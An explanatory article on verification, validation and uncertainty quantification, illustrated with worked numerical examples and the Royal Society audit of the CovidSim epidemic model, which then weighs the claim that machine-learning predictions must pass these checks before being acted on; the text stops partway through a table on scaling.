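# Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for machine learning, and when an AI prediction can be acted on

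## What verification, validation and uncertainty quantification are

Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) are checks that engineers run on a computer simulation before they rely on its results. A simulation is a program that solves equations describing some part of the world, such as the flow of air over a wing. Verification checks that the program solves those equations correctly. Validation compares the program's predictions with observations to test whether the equations describe the world well enough for the intended use. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) identifies the sources of error in a prediction and estimates how far off the prediction could be.

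Engineers designed these checks for programs based on equations that people had written. Machine-learning systems now forecast the weather, read mammograms and warn hospital staff of infections, mostly without such equations. People disagree about whether the same checks carry over to these systems, and whether a prediction must pass them before anyone acts on it.

*Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), which the US National Research Council wrote at the request of the Department of Energy and the Air Force, gives definitions that are widely though not universally accepted. It defines verification as determining how accurately a program solves the equations of the mathematical model, and validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) requires accounting for all the sources of uncertainty in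 a calculated result and working out how much each contributes. The council adds that verification and validation each measure the size of a difference rather than give a yes or no answer.

Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification apply to one output of a model at a time. Engineers use the term "quantity of interest" for the output that a decision depends on. A model of a bridge may predict the average stress in a beam very well but the maximum stress badly. If the beam breaks at its most stressed point, an accurate average doesn't show whether it will hold.

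According to Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, the philosophy behind verification and validation came from operations research and systems engineering. Specialists in fluid dynamics then pioneered the practical methods of validation. The US Department of Defense published definitions in 1994, and the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics amended them to make clear that verification covers the accuracy of the numerical solution. The motive was partly to save money, because makers of cars and aircraft wanted to build fewer prototypes. Oberkampf and colleagues also mention events that nobody can stage, such as the failure of a full-scale reactor containment building, a fire spreading through a high-rise office block, and a nuclear weapon in a transport accident. Nuclear weapons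 became the extreme case in 1992, when the United States stopped its test explosions. The directors of three national laboratories must still report every year on the state of the stockpile. The National Research Council describes how they do this with simulations, non-nuclear experiments, old test data and expert judgement.

### Code verification and solution verification

Verification has two parts. Code verification checks whether the program correctly carries out the intended method. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular calculation. Even a correct program produces this error, because a computer replaces smoothly varying quantities with values at a finite number of points.

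A small calculation shows both parts at work. The function x⁴ has, by ordinary calculus, a slope of exactly 4 at x = 1. Suppose a program has to estimate that slope from values of the function alone. One method, the centred difference, takes the value a small step h to the right of the point, subtracts the value the same step to the left, and divides by the distance between them:

slope ≈ [f(1 + h) − f(1 − h)] / 2h

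With a step of 0.1 this gives 4.04, and with a step of 0.05 it gives 4.01. In theory, the error of a centred difference shrinks with the square of the step (second-order accuracy), so halving the step should cut the error to a quarter. The error falls from 0.04 to 0.01, as expected.

Now suppose the programmer mistakenly codes a one-sided formula, [f(1 + h) − f(1)] / h. The results are 4.641 and 4.310.

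| Step h | Centred difference | Error | One-sided formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.040 | 0.040 | 4.641 | 0.641 |
| 0.05 | 4.010 | 0.010 | 4.310 | 0.310 |

The mistaken results approach the right answer as the step shrinks, so a programmer who checked only for improvement would be satisfied. But the error has only halved. The observed order of accuracy is the logarithm of the ratio of the two errors divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the two steps. It is 2 for the centred difference and about 1.05 for the one-sided formula. Since the intended method is second-order, the program must contain a bug. In the encyclopedia article *Verification*, Roy ranks this order-of-accuracy test as the most rigorous criterion for code verification.

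The test needs a problem with a known answer, and the equations of real engineering seldom have one. Engineers therefore use the method of manufactured solutions. They choose any convenient smooth function, substitute it into the equations, and add whatever is left over to the equations as a source term. The chosen function then solves the altered equations exactly, even if it makes no physical sense. In Roy's example of steady heat conduction in two dimensions, the observed order converged to the expected value of two on grids from 9 × 9 points up to 129 × 129. Salari and Knupp write in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that the procedure can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, though their blind tests also showed kinds of mistake that it cannot expose, such as a bug that slows a program without changing its answers. No number of passed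 tests proves a complex code free of errors. That would take formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

Solution verification starts where the known answers run out. An engineer who did not know that the slope was 4 could still estimate it from the two centred-difference results by Richardson extrapolation. If the error shrinks at a known rate, the gap between a coarse and a fine calculation shows how much error remains in the fine one. For a second-order method and a halved step, the formula is

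estimate = fine + (fine − coarse) / (2² − 1) = 4.01 + (4.01 − 4.04) / 3 = 4.00

so the fine calculation is off by about 0.01. The extrapolation hits the true value exactly here only because x⁴ is so simple; some error usually remains. For that reason engineers often multiply the estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5 the engineer would report 4.01 ± 0.015. A third calculation checks the assumption about the rate. A step of 0.2 gives 4.16, the successive results differ by 0.12 and then 0.03, and the ratio of four again indicates second order, this time without any use of the true answer.

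None of this is reliable if the engineer skips code verification. If the engineer ran the buggy one-sided program, believed it to be second-order and extrapolated, the estimate would be 4.20 and the apparent error 0.11, when the real error is 0.31. A program that differentiated x⁵ by mistake would be even more misleading, because its results would converge to 5 at a perfect second-order rate. The engineer therefore needs to compare the program's results with a known answer, since its runs can agree with each other and still be wrong.

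### Validation for a purpose

Verification checks the mathematics, and a perfectly verified program may still solve the wrong equations. The National Research Council illustrates validation with a bowling ball. The quantity of interest is the time the ball takes to fall 100 metres, but the only tower available is 60 metres high. The model assumes a constant acceleration g and no air resistance, so the time is √(2 × height / g). The example treats g as uncertain, between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, which gives a time of between 4.1 and 5.0 seconds for the 100-metre fall. Timed drops from 10 to 50 metres then narrow the range of g. Adjusting a simulation's parameters to fit observations in this way is called tuning, or calibration among engineers. The validation experiment comes afterwards and uses a drop from 60 metres that played no part in the tuning, and the measured time agrees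 well with the prediction.

The National Research Council concedes that it is hard to quantify formally how much confidence this agreement gives in the prediction for 100 metres. The required accuracy can be settled, and it depends on how the prediction will be used. Predicting the time to within two seconds hardly requires the tuning, but predicting it to within a tenth of a second requires much more evidence than one extra drop. The council therefore finds that nobody can justify calling a model simply "validated". A proper statement names the quantity of interest, the accuracy, and the domain of applicability, meaning the range of conditions over which the evidence holds. Medical regulators have made much the same idea a formal requirement, under the name context of use.

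Air slows a basketball noticeably, so the model that did well for the bowling ball predicts the wrong times for a basketball, and no single value of g makes it accurate for both. This is model-form error, which remains whatever values the parameters take because the structure of the model is wrong. One remedy is to estimate a correction from the data, here an extra time proportional to the height of the drop and dependent on the ball's size and density. The corrected model fits the measured drops much better. But the correction comes from the measurements rather than the physics of air resistance, and the council regards the corrected model's predictions for greater heights as suspect. It calls model inadequacy the most difficult part of VVUQ and arguably the most important, since a careful account of every other uncertainty may mean nothing if the model is grossly wrong.

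Predicting a softball's drop time is an interpolation if only size and density are considered, because both fall within the range of the balls already tested. But a softball has a different surface, and the model has no term for surface. One could add surface to the list of relevant features, and then wind, humidity, spin and elasticity. The National Research Council points out that with enough features, practically every new case lies outside the region that past cases enclose, which makes its prediction an extrapolation. Someone who knows the subject then has to judge which differences matter.

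### Chance, ignorance and the size of the error

A prediction can have two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the system itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The National Research Council illustrates them with a stockpile of weapons. In one case, the factory turns out 10% duds at random. In the other, the design rests on speculative science that nobody can test, and experts put the chance that the science is wrong at 10%, in which case no weapon works. Any single weapon has a 10% chance of failing in both cases, so that figure alone does not distinguish them. The chance that two weapons both fail is 1% with random duds and 10% with the doubtful science. For a hundred weapons, the chance that all of them fail is close to zero with random duds but still 10% with the doubtful science. More research could also remove the doubt about the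 science, but it would not identify the duds unless somebody could inspect the weapons.

To quantify uncertainty, analysts usually give each uncertain input a range or a probability distribution, run the simulation many times with values drawn from these, and look at the spread of the results. A full account also needs the numerical error estimated by solution verification, the natural variability of the system, and the model-form error. The National Research Council found that common practice paid substantially less attention to sources of uncertainty other than the inputs, so an error bar may be narrow only because the analyst left some of these sources out.

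Forecasts of recurring events are easier to assess, because anyone can check them against what happened. The National Research Council compares two ways of forecasting the next day's maximum temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. Assuming that tomorrow will be like today gives a forecast within 14°F of the actual maximum on 90% of days, while the National Weather Service's forecast is within 6°F equally often. A year of forecasts and thermometer readings is enough to establish this, without any understanding of how the service's models work or where they depart from the real atmosphere. The method is appealing for machine learning, where the inner workings are hard to interpret, but it requires plentiful observations of what the model predicts, under the conditions in which people will use it.

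### Neural networks and the held-out test

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers, such as the pixels of a scan, into another, such as the probability of a tumour, through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called weights, and a large network has millions or billions of them. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs with the known answers for many examples and changing each weight slightly to reduce the error. A network with so many weights can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers keep back part of the data and measure the network's error on it after training. This is called the held-out test. The National Research Council also recommends holdout tests for simulations, as a way to demonstrate that a model can predict under new conditions, such as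 the bowling ball's new height. In machine learning the conditions are often not new, because developers commonly split one collection of data at random. The held-out scans then come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training scans, and any mistake in how a hospital recorded its diagnoses affects both sets. A good score shows that the network has done more than memorise its training examples. It does not show how well the network will do after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the network is used on, or whether its errors are small enough for a particular decision. Validation in the engineers' sense requires independent observations and a tolerance based on the intended use. External validation, a test on data from another place, time or population, comes closer to this, provided someone has also set the tolerance.

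### When a prediction is actionable

*Reliability and reproducibility in computational science* (Coveney, Groen and Hoekstra) calls predictions "actionable" when they are credible enough to base important decisions on. *VECMAtk* (Groen, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021), a paper on software for the three checks, treats VVUQ as essential to determining whether decision-makers can rely on a result. How credible a prediction must be depends on the decision, and in simple cases one can calculate it.

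Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease, and missing the disease is nine times as bad as treating needlessly. If the probability of disease is p, the expected harm is 9p without treatment and 1 − p with it. Treatment is the better choice when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is greater than 10%. This 10% is the decision threshold. A prediction is actionable for this decision if it is reliable enough to show which side of the threshold the patient is on.

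Suppose a model puts the risk at 15%, and treatment does more good than harm above a threshold of 10%. If the uncertainty is 2 percentage points either way, the risk lies between 13% and 17%, and treatment is justified across the whole range. If the uncertainty is 10 points, the range runs from 5% to 25% and includes risks at which treatment would do more harm than good. The National Research Council describes how the US weapons laboratories make the same comparison by dividing the margin by the uncertainty. Here the margin is the 5 points between the estimate and the threshold, so the ratio is 2.5 for the narrow range and 0.5 for the wide one. When the ratio falls towards one, the laboratories try to increase the margin or reduce the uncertainty.

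A doctor who maximises expected value and has to choose today should treat in both cases, whether the range is narrow or wide. Expected harm is linear in the risk, so only the average risk matters, and that is 15% in both cases. Among 100 such patients, treating everyone means 85 needless treatments at 1 unit of harm each, or 85 units. Treating no one means 15 missed cases at 9 units each, or 135 units.

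The width of the range also affects whether the doctor should find out more before treating. Suppose, for simplicity, that the true risk is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. If the doctor knew which it was, they would withhold treatment at 5%, for a harm of 45 units per 100 patients, and treat at 25%, for a harm of 75. The average is 60, compared with 85 for treating everyone without knowing. Better information can therefore prevent up to 25 units of harm per 100 patients, and a further test is worth doing first if it does less harm than this, including the harm of delay. If the risk is either 13% or 17%, the doctor would treat in both cases, so the information has no value for this decision.

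An appendix on decision analysis from the National Academies describes alternatives to expected value that consider the whole range of possible outcomes and set an explicit level of tolerable risk. A regulator who followed such a rule might accept the prediction with the narrow range and refuse the one with the wide range, although the central estimate is the same. Under either approach, the range has to reflect the real uncertainty. A figure of 2 points that leaves out model-form error, or that was measured on held-out data from a different hospital, could lead the doctor to skip a test that was worth having.

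Sometimes a decision cannot wait for a better model. The National Research Council describes two extreme attitudes to imperfect models: treating the best available model as if it were reality, and rejecting any model that has not been proved accurate. It finds the scientific basis for the first weak, but understands its appeal when officials must decide whether to evacuate a coast before a possible tsunami. Rejecting every unproven model can lead to inaction when action is needed, even though it sounds more rigorous.

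## CovidSim: the three checks applied to an epidemic simulation

CovidSim is a computer program that simulates an epidemic person by person. It divides a map of Britain into squares one kilometre wide, populates them to match census data, and assigns each person to a household and, where relevant, a school, university or workplace. People infect one another in these places and in chance meetings elsewhere. Researchers at Imperial College London adapted the program from one they had written for pandemic influenza. In March 2020 it produced the results in the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually known as Report 9.

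Report 9 compared two strategies. Mitigation slows an epidemic but lets it run its course. Suppression reduces the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, to below 1, so that new cases fall. The Imperial team concluded that only suppression was viable, because mitigation would overwhelm hospitals. The government's scientific advisers saw the report on 16 March, and the Prime Minister announced a lockdown on 23 March.

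Doubts about the model grew over the following months. According to the University of Amsterdam (2020), the Royal Society commissioned an independent team under the computational scientist Peter Coveney to test it. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) reported the team's findings in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*.

### Reproducing the published results

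The auditors first tried to reproduce Report 9's numbers with the original code, which Imperial had not released. They reproduced them exactly in Microsoft's Azure cloud but failed on a Linux machine. The auditors did not look for the cause because Imperial no longer supported that version. They did most of their work on the open-source version, which Imperial had rewritten with help from Microsoft and GitHub. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) also used the rewritten code and obtained essentially the same tables as Report 9.

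Reproducing a result is a weaker check than verification, because a program with a bug can give the same wrong answer every time. The order-of-accuracy test could not be used, because nobody knows the exact solution for an epidemic among millions of simulated people. Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, concedes in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), written for the UK's public inquiry, that formal verification is rarely feasible for any but the simplest epidemic models. His team relied on indirect checks, such as whether CovidSim without its households, schools and workplaces behaves much like a simple model that only counts how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Imperial later repeated the UK calculations with a simpler model of this kind and got almost identical results. That makes a serious coding error unlikely, but it is little evidence against errors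 in the assumptions, because Imperial used the same estimates of severity in both models.

### From 940 parameters to 19

The input files contain 940 parameters, but many, such as those for vaccination, had no role in the 2020 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, Edeling and colleagues picked out 60 that might matter and sorted them into three groups, for interventions, the disease, and geography. They gave each parameter a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in the range as equally likely. After a trial set of runs for each group, they kept the 19 parameters that had shown an effect, five of which appear below.

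| Parameter | Value in Report 9 | Range in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Latent period: days from infection to becoming infectious | 4.59 | 3–6 |
| Community contacts under social distancing, as a fraction of normal | 0.25 | 0.15–0.35 |
| Days before a suspected case isolates | 1 | 0.5–3.5 |
| Fraction of households that comply with quarantine | 0.50 | 0.50–0.90 |
| Fraction of infections with symptoms | 0.66 | 0.40–0.80 |

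Experts could not shorten a list of neural network weights in the same way, because nobody can judge whether a single weight is plausible the way an epidemiologist can judge a latent period of nine days.

Even 19 parameters are too many to test exhaustively. Three values of each, in every combination, would take 3¹⁹ runs, which is more than a billion, and the auditors had a budget of 3,000 runs per scenario. They used dimension-adaptive sampling, which concentrates the runs on the parameters that matter most:

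1. Run the simulation with every parameter at a single value.
2. Fit a simple formula, a polynomial, to the results so far.
3. Try out several possible refinements, each of which adds new values for one parameter or for a combination. Run the simulation at the new points and compare its output with the formula's prediction.
4. Keep the refinement for which the formula was most wrong, and return to step 2.

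A parameter that never passes step 4 stays at its single value and adds nothing to the calculated uncertainty. The method works well if a few parameters cause most of the variation in the output. Related methods search for influential combinations of parameters, called active subspaces. This method could miss two parameters that matter only together, because it tests a combination only after it has refined each member separately.

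The auditors used their own software, EasyVVUQ, part of the toolkit of the EU-funded project VECMA (Verified Exascale Computing for Multiscale Applications). EasyVVUQ does not depend on how a simulation works internally. The user supplies a template of the input file and a probability distribution for each uncertain number. The software selects combinations of values, writes an input file for each and analyses the outputs, while a companion program, FabSim3, manages the runs on a supercomputer. Jancauskas, Richardson and colleagues (2021) archived the version the auditors used as *EasyVVUQ*, so others can repeat the analysis.

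### A higher average and a long tail

Edeling and colleagues examined two of Report 9's suppression scenarios. Both include isolation of suspected cases, household quarantine, social distancing, and school and university closures. Distancing and closures start when weekly admissions to intensive care exceed one threshold and stop when admissions fall below another. The first scenario has thresholds of 60 and 15 and an initial reproduction number (R₀) of 2.4. The second has thresholds of 400 and 300 and an R₀ of 2.6, which are the settings that led to the most predicted deaths in Report 9.

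For the first scenario, Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths, and the rewritten code gave 9,500 with the same parameter values. The average over the auditors' distribution was almost twice as high. The distribution's long upper tail included a small probability of five or six times as many deaths as in Report 9. In both scenarios, the single prediction lay near the bottom of the range containing 68% of the probability.

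The average may be higher for at least two reasons. Epidemics grow exponentially, so a change that speeds up the spread adds more deaths than an equal change that slows it prevents. Some of the auditors' ranges were also not centred on Report 9's values. Report 9 assumed that suspected cases isolate after one day, whereas the middle of the auditors' range is two days, and a longer delay means more infections. Part of the increase may therefore come from the choice of ranges, although the range for household compliance has the opposite effect. In a distribution with a long upper tail, the most probable value is lower than the average, although the University of Amsterdam described the average as the most probable outcome.

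In the second scenario, deaths reach 50,000 after about 600 days with the default values, but in less than 200 days with other plausible values and the same policy. A single prediction would not reveal this difference. Edeling and Crommelin, two of the auditors, point out that this matters most when there is a hard limit, such as the number of intensive-care beds. One run may stay below the limit while many other plausible runs exceed it.

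### How much the code amplifies uncertainty

To measure how sensitive the code is overall, the auditors compared the relative spread of the outputs with that of the inputs. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a latent period anywhere between 3 and 6 days, the mean is 4.5, the standard deviation is 0.87 and the coefficient is 0.19. The amplification ratio is

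ratio = average coefficient of variation of the output / average coefficient of variation of the inputs

where the output is the cumulative number of deaths, averaged over the days of the simulation. In the first scenario the ratio was 0.610 / 0.195, or about 3.1. In the second it was 0.387 / 0.195, or about 2.0.

Exponential growth explains much of this. If cases double every five days, they multiply by 256 in 40 days. If they double every four days, they multiply by 1,024, so a 20% shorter doubling time produces four times as many cases.

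A ratio of three doesn't show that CovidSim is unusually unstable, because it compares the spread of an output that depends on all 19 inputs with the spread of a typical single input. A program that only multiplied 19 independent inputs together, each with a coefficient of variation of 0.195, would have a ratio of about 5. The ratio is still useful for comparing scenarios within one model.

### Which parameters matter

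The auditors then calculated how much of the spread came from each parameter. As an invented example with two parameters, suppose that people isolate either early or late, that distancing is either strong or weak, and that all four combinations are equally likely.

| Deaths (thousands) | Strong distancing | Weak distancing |
|---|---|---|
| Early isolation | 14 | 16 |
| Late isolation | 18 | 32 |

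The mean is 20 and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 50. With early isolation the average number of deaths is 15, and with late isolation it is 25. The variance of these two averages is 25. The first-order Sobol index of a parameter is this variance divided by the total:

S = variance of the average output for each value of the parameter / total variance of the output

The index for isolation is 25 / 50, or 50%. For distancing, the two averages are 16 and 24, which gives 16 / 50, or 32%. The remaining 18% of the variance comes from an interaction, because late isolation does far more damage when distancing is weak. The index also measures how much the variance would fall, on average, if an input were known, so finding out when people isolate would cut it by half on average.

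Three of CovidSim's 19 parameters accounted for about 50% of the variance in the first scenario and 67% in the second. They were the latent period, the contacts remaining under social distancing, and the delay before suspected cases isolate. The first-order indices of all 19 parameters summed to a little under 80% in the first scenario and about 90% in the second, and interactions between parameters made up the rest.

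Each of the three parameters directly affects how fast the virus spreads. The latent period sets how soon a newly infected person can infect others, so it matters most in the first weeks, when growth is fastest. The distancing parameter scales the whole population's community contacts while the measure lasts. The isolation delay determines how long infectious people keep meeting others. But a Sobol index also depends on the range the analyst chose. The delay has a coefficient of variation of 0.43, more than twice the average, and a narrower range would have made it look less important.

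### Comparison with the recorded deaths

The predicted ranges did not contain the deaths the UK recorded. The second scenario came closer than the first, but in both the simulated epidemic took off too late. The auditors tried a third set of 3,000 runs with thresholds of 238 and 46, which they had estimated from hospital data, but the fit hardly improved. Chance inside the simulation could not explain the gap either, because changing the random numbers affected the results much less than changing the parameter values did.

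The auditors had varied 19 parameters but had kept the scenario and the structure of the model fixed, and an error in either could have caused the gap. There is good evidence that the scenario was wrong. Rice and colleagues found that CovidSim tracks the recorded deaths well with an earlier start and an R₀ between about 3.0 and 3.5, whereas Report 9 had considered values from 2.0 to 2.6. Ferguson gives similar reasons. He says his team had set the start of the simulated epidemic to match the 20 deaths reported in Great Britain by 14 March, when testing was too limited to detect every death from the virus. The virus was also spreading faster than the early data from Wuhan had suggested, and his team later put R₀ at 2.8 to 3.

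CovidSim's structure was also incomplete, because it did not explicitly model spread within hospitals and care homes, where a significant share of UK infections occurred. Rice and colleagues' good fit doesn't show that this omission was harmless, because they chose the settings after seeing the deaths, which is tuning rather than validation. They also acknowledge that changes to other scenario settings could also fit the data.

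Edeling and colleagues emphasise that the Imperial team had not claimed to forecast the number of deaths. Ferguson distinguishes a forecast, which usually covers a few weeks, from a scenario, which explores what would happen under a given policy. The government never followed any of Report 9's policies exactly, so a mismatch with the recorded deaths is weaker evidence against the model than it would be against a forecast. Rice and colleagues write that the lack of the right parameter values in early March was not a failure of the model. Coveney judged that the Imperial team "did the best job possible under the circumstances".

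### What officials could rely on

Ferguson argues that the case against mitigation was secure because projected deaths and hospital admissions are proportional to the assumed severity of the disease. Report 9 assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, but Ferguson says mitigation would have overwhelmed the health service even at 0.3% or lower. He is defending his own work, but the proportionality is easy to check, and modellers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine got very similar results from a separate model. For this decision, the margin was large compared with the uncertainty. The audit did not test that margin, because both of its scenarios were versions of suppression.

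The choice among suppression policies had much less margin for error. Ferguson accepts that with the faster growth seen in March, only the most intensive package in Report 9 could be expected to bring R below 1. By 22 March, weekly admissions to intensive care had also passed 400, the highest threshold in the report's suppression scenarios. Officials could have learned something here from a range of outcomes that they could not learn from a single figure. Ferguson says that his team lacked the time for a wider analysis, and that with more time they would mainly have varied the assumed effectiveness of social distancing and household quarantine.

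### What to measure next

The Sobol indices suggest where better data would help most. Early studies of infected people and their contacts can narrow the estimate of the latent period, while surveys can show how far people reduce their contacts and how quickly they isolate. CWI (2021), the Dutch research institute where Edeling works, notes that government policy can influence both behaviours. A health service that gets people to isolate sooner therefore reduces infections as well as uncertainty. The geographical parameters had comparatively little effect, so refining them is less urgent.

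Better values for these three parameters would not have closed the gap with the recorded deaths. Closing it required testing and surveillance to show how widely the virus had already spread and how fast infections were growing. Imperial began fitting CovidSim to data with a simple method later in March 2020, added care homes in May and introduced a more sophisticated fitting method in July. Edeling and colleagues propose building a surrogate, a fast imitation of CovidSim that takes only the most influential parameters as inputs. Modellers could run it often enough to update the ranges as data arrive, and repeat this for several scenarios to include uncertainty about the scenario itself.

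Coveney recommends that modellers always run such simulations as ensembles, as weather forecasters do. But an ensemble from a single model cannot show the effect of processes that the model leaves out. Nguyen (2024) argues that advisers should therefore use their own judgement to turn a model's output into a statement about the real world, and say how confident they are in it, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. They should not pass on the raw output as a projection.

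## The claim that AI must pass these checks before anyone acts on it

Coveney and Highfield (2026), in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI*, argue that AI predictions become actionable "if and only if" they pass VVUQ. By "actionable" they mean that people can be confident enough in a prediction's reliability, within a stated uncertainty, to use it in critical circumstances such as patient care. The article is an opinion piece by Coveney, who led the audit of CovidSim, and Roger Highfield, who works at the Science Museum in London. Part of it relies on calculations by Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, and Succi also edited the 2026 article.

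Coveney and Highfield's strongest argument is that a doctor who acts on an AI system's prediction cannot know how much to trust it. A wrong answer can look as plausible as a right one. For a simulation, VVUQ can show how far off a prediction might be and which measurements would improve it. Coveney and Highfield think that current AI systems offer neither, for reasons involving the weights, the training data and the way computers store numbers.

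### Weights without physical meaning

The CovidSim audit showed that a better measurement of the latent period would reduce the uncertainty in the prediction. Coveney and Highfield point out that neural networks have no equivalent step. Even if analysts found the weights responsible for most of the uncertainty, they would not know what to adjust, because no weight represents a physical quantity.

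For example, suppose a very small network takes two numbers, x and y, computes x + y in its first unit and x − y in its second, and outputs twice the first plus three times the second. If we swap the two units along with their output weights, the first output weight changes from 2 to 3, but the network gives the same answer for every x and y. That weight therefore has no true value that an experiment could find.

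Developers can still reduce a network's errors without interpreting its weights. If a network that reads scans makes most of its mistakes on one make of scanner, they can collect more scans from that machine, retrain the network and test it on new scans. Coveney and Highfield object that more data is neither necessary nor sufficient for better predictions. That is true of data in general, but it is a weaker objection to data chosen to fill a known gap. Still, the CovidSim auditors used Sobol indices to estimate in advance how much each measurement would help, whereas a developer usually has to retrain the network to find out. Coveney and Highfield also regard the usual methods for estimating uncertainty over weights as ad hoc and prone to underestimate it.

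### Data outside the training range

Developers usually train and test a network on what Coveney and Highfield call a closed universe of data. Coveney and Highfield give the example of face recognition, which has worked less well for people from some ethnic minorities because lighter-skinned faces dominated the training sets. They also cite an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a network on the orbits of planets and then adapted it to new physics problems. The orbits contained enough information to derive Newton's law of gravity, since acceleration is the second derivative of position. The network instead learned shortcuts that worked only for particular tasks. A shortcut that fits the known orbits may fail on a new one, such as that of an undiscovered comet, where Newton's law would still apply.

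A very large data set may not solve this problem. Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, consider how long a system that follows fixed laws takes to return to a state close to an earlier one. The average wait is one divided by the probability of being near that state, a result called Kac's lemma. Suppose ten quantities describe the system, and each is equally likely to be in any of ten ranges, independently of the others, which gives 10¹⁰ combinations. If the system changes once a day, a given combination recurs on average every 27 million years, so the records will almost never contain a close match for today's state.

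Real quantities depend on one another, which can make the wait for a close match much shorter, and a network doesn't need a close match if it has learned a pattern that holds more widely. Equations have limits too. In the National Research Council's example, a basketball fell more slowly than predicted by a model that left out air resistance. But a physicist knows the model omits that force and can say in advance which balls it will get wrong, while the developer of a network often learns which cases it gets wrong only from its failures.

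### Correlations that appear by chance

Calude and Longo also prove that every sufficiently large data set contains regularities, whatever the data are about. For example, any nine coin tosses include three equally spaced tosses with the same result, although eight tosses can avoid this, as HHTTHHTT does. Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics, extends this to more complicated patterns and shows that, for any type of correlation, every data set above a certain size contains it. Random data contain these patterns too, so finding one is not evidence of a real connection. Calude and Longo conclude that most correlations in very large data sets are spurious.

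Coveney and Succi estimate the ratio of true correlations to spurious ones at around 10⁻³⁹. They take this from the fraction of all possible strings of 1,024 zeros and ones that are regular enough to be reproduced from a description about 13% shorter. But real data are not a random selection from all possible strings. Nearly every possible sequence of a thousand letters is gibberish, yet a library contains very little gibberish. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of the correlations in an actual training set are spurious.

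Chance correlations are a problem when someone searches through many variables. A thousand unrelated variables form 499,500 pairs. If a statistical test wrongly flags one pair in a thousand, it will flag about 500. Repeating the test on a second, independent set of records removes nearly all of them, because each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flagged again. Testing a model on held-out data protects against chance patterns in the same way.

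A held-out test does not protect against a correlation that is stable in the data but irrelevant to the disease. If a hospital scans its sickest patients with a portable machine, a network can predict illness from the look of that machine's images, and will do just as well on held-out scans from the same hospital. Detecting this requires external validation or someone who knows how the hospital works. Calude and Longo reach a similar conclusion. They object to the idea, which the magazine editor Chris Anderson popularised in 2008, that correlations can replace theory if there is enough data, but not to data science itself.

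### Rounding error

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits. Coveney and Succi show how this rounding affects the centred difference estimate of the slope of x⁴ at x = 1. The method's error, 4h², shrinks with the step h. In single precision, a common format that keeps about seven digits, rounding adds an error of up to roughly 10⁻⁷ to each function value. The calculation divides this error by 2h, so the rounding error in the slope grows as h shrinks.

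| Step h | Error of the method | Rounding error (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.000005 |
| 0.001 | 0.000004 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000004 | 0.0005 |

Reducing the step below about 0.001 makes the answer worse. Coveney and Succi call this a roundoff wall and suspect that large AI systems have similar ones.

Repeated calculations can produce much larger errors. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole part, and repeats. If the starting number is one third, the exact results alternate between two thirds and one third forever. But a computer stores one third as a finite string of binary digits, and each step removes one of them. In single precision, the result reaches zero after 25 steps and stays there. Coveney and Highfield cite research that found serious errors of this kind in a family of similar calculations.

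They also argue that large networks have more weights than the roughly four billion numbers that single precision can represent, so many weights must share a value and become redundant. This is their weakest premise, because equal weights have different effects if they multiply different inputs. Rounding is also less of a threat to validation than to verification. Rounding errors move a simulation away from the exact solution of its equations, but a network that classifies scans has no such solution. If developers test the network at the numerical precision doctors will use, the measured error rate already includes the effects of rounding.

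### Big AI

Coveney and Highfield propose combining machine learning with physical theory, which they call "Big AI". Developers would build conservation laws and symmetries into a network's structure, join the network to equations that people understand, and give each parameter a physical meaning where possible. They could then use VVUQ to find what to improve, as with a simulation.

The physics-informed neural network is an existing example. Suppose a network takes a time and outputs the height of a falling ball. Ordinary training penalises the gap between the predicted and measured heights. Physics-informed training adds a second penalty whenever the predicted downward acceleration differs from g, the acceleration due to gravity, even at times with no measurement. Training therefore favours predictions that follow the law of motion beyond the last data point. According to Coveney and Highfield,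 such networks have outperformed purely data-driven ones in fluid dynamics. They also mention NowcastNet, a short-range rainfall forecaster that combines flow equations with deep learning.

A built-in law helps only if it is the right one. For a basketball, the penalty above would push the network towards the wrong answer, because the law leaves out air resistance. Coveney and Highfield acknowledge that their approach requires well-understood equations and may struggle in economics and social systems, where such laws are unknown or poorly defined. Much of medicine has the same difficulty. For example, nobody has an equation for whether a patient will develop sepsis. Coveney and Highfield also describe VVUQ for machine learning as being at an early stage, and list standard procedures for it as a goal for the next one to three years. Taken literally, "only if" would therefore rule out acting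 on most current AI predictions in critical circumstances, including many that Big AI could not replace.

### The arithmetic of scaling

Developers have another answer to unreliable predictions, which is to build larger models. Coveney and Succi argue that for large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word, this is hopelessly expensive. If the error falls as a power of the resources N, then

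error = A / N^α

and cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times the resources. The exponent α determines everything, as a comparison with two standard numerical methods shows.

| Calculation | Exponent α | Resources to halve the error | Resources to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order grid method in one dimension | 2 | × 1.4 | × 3.2 |
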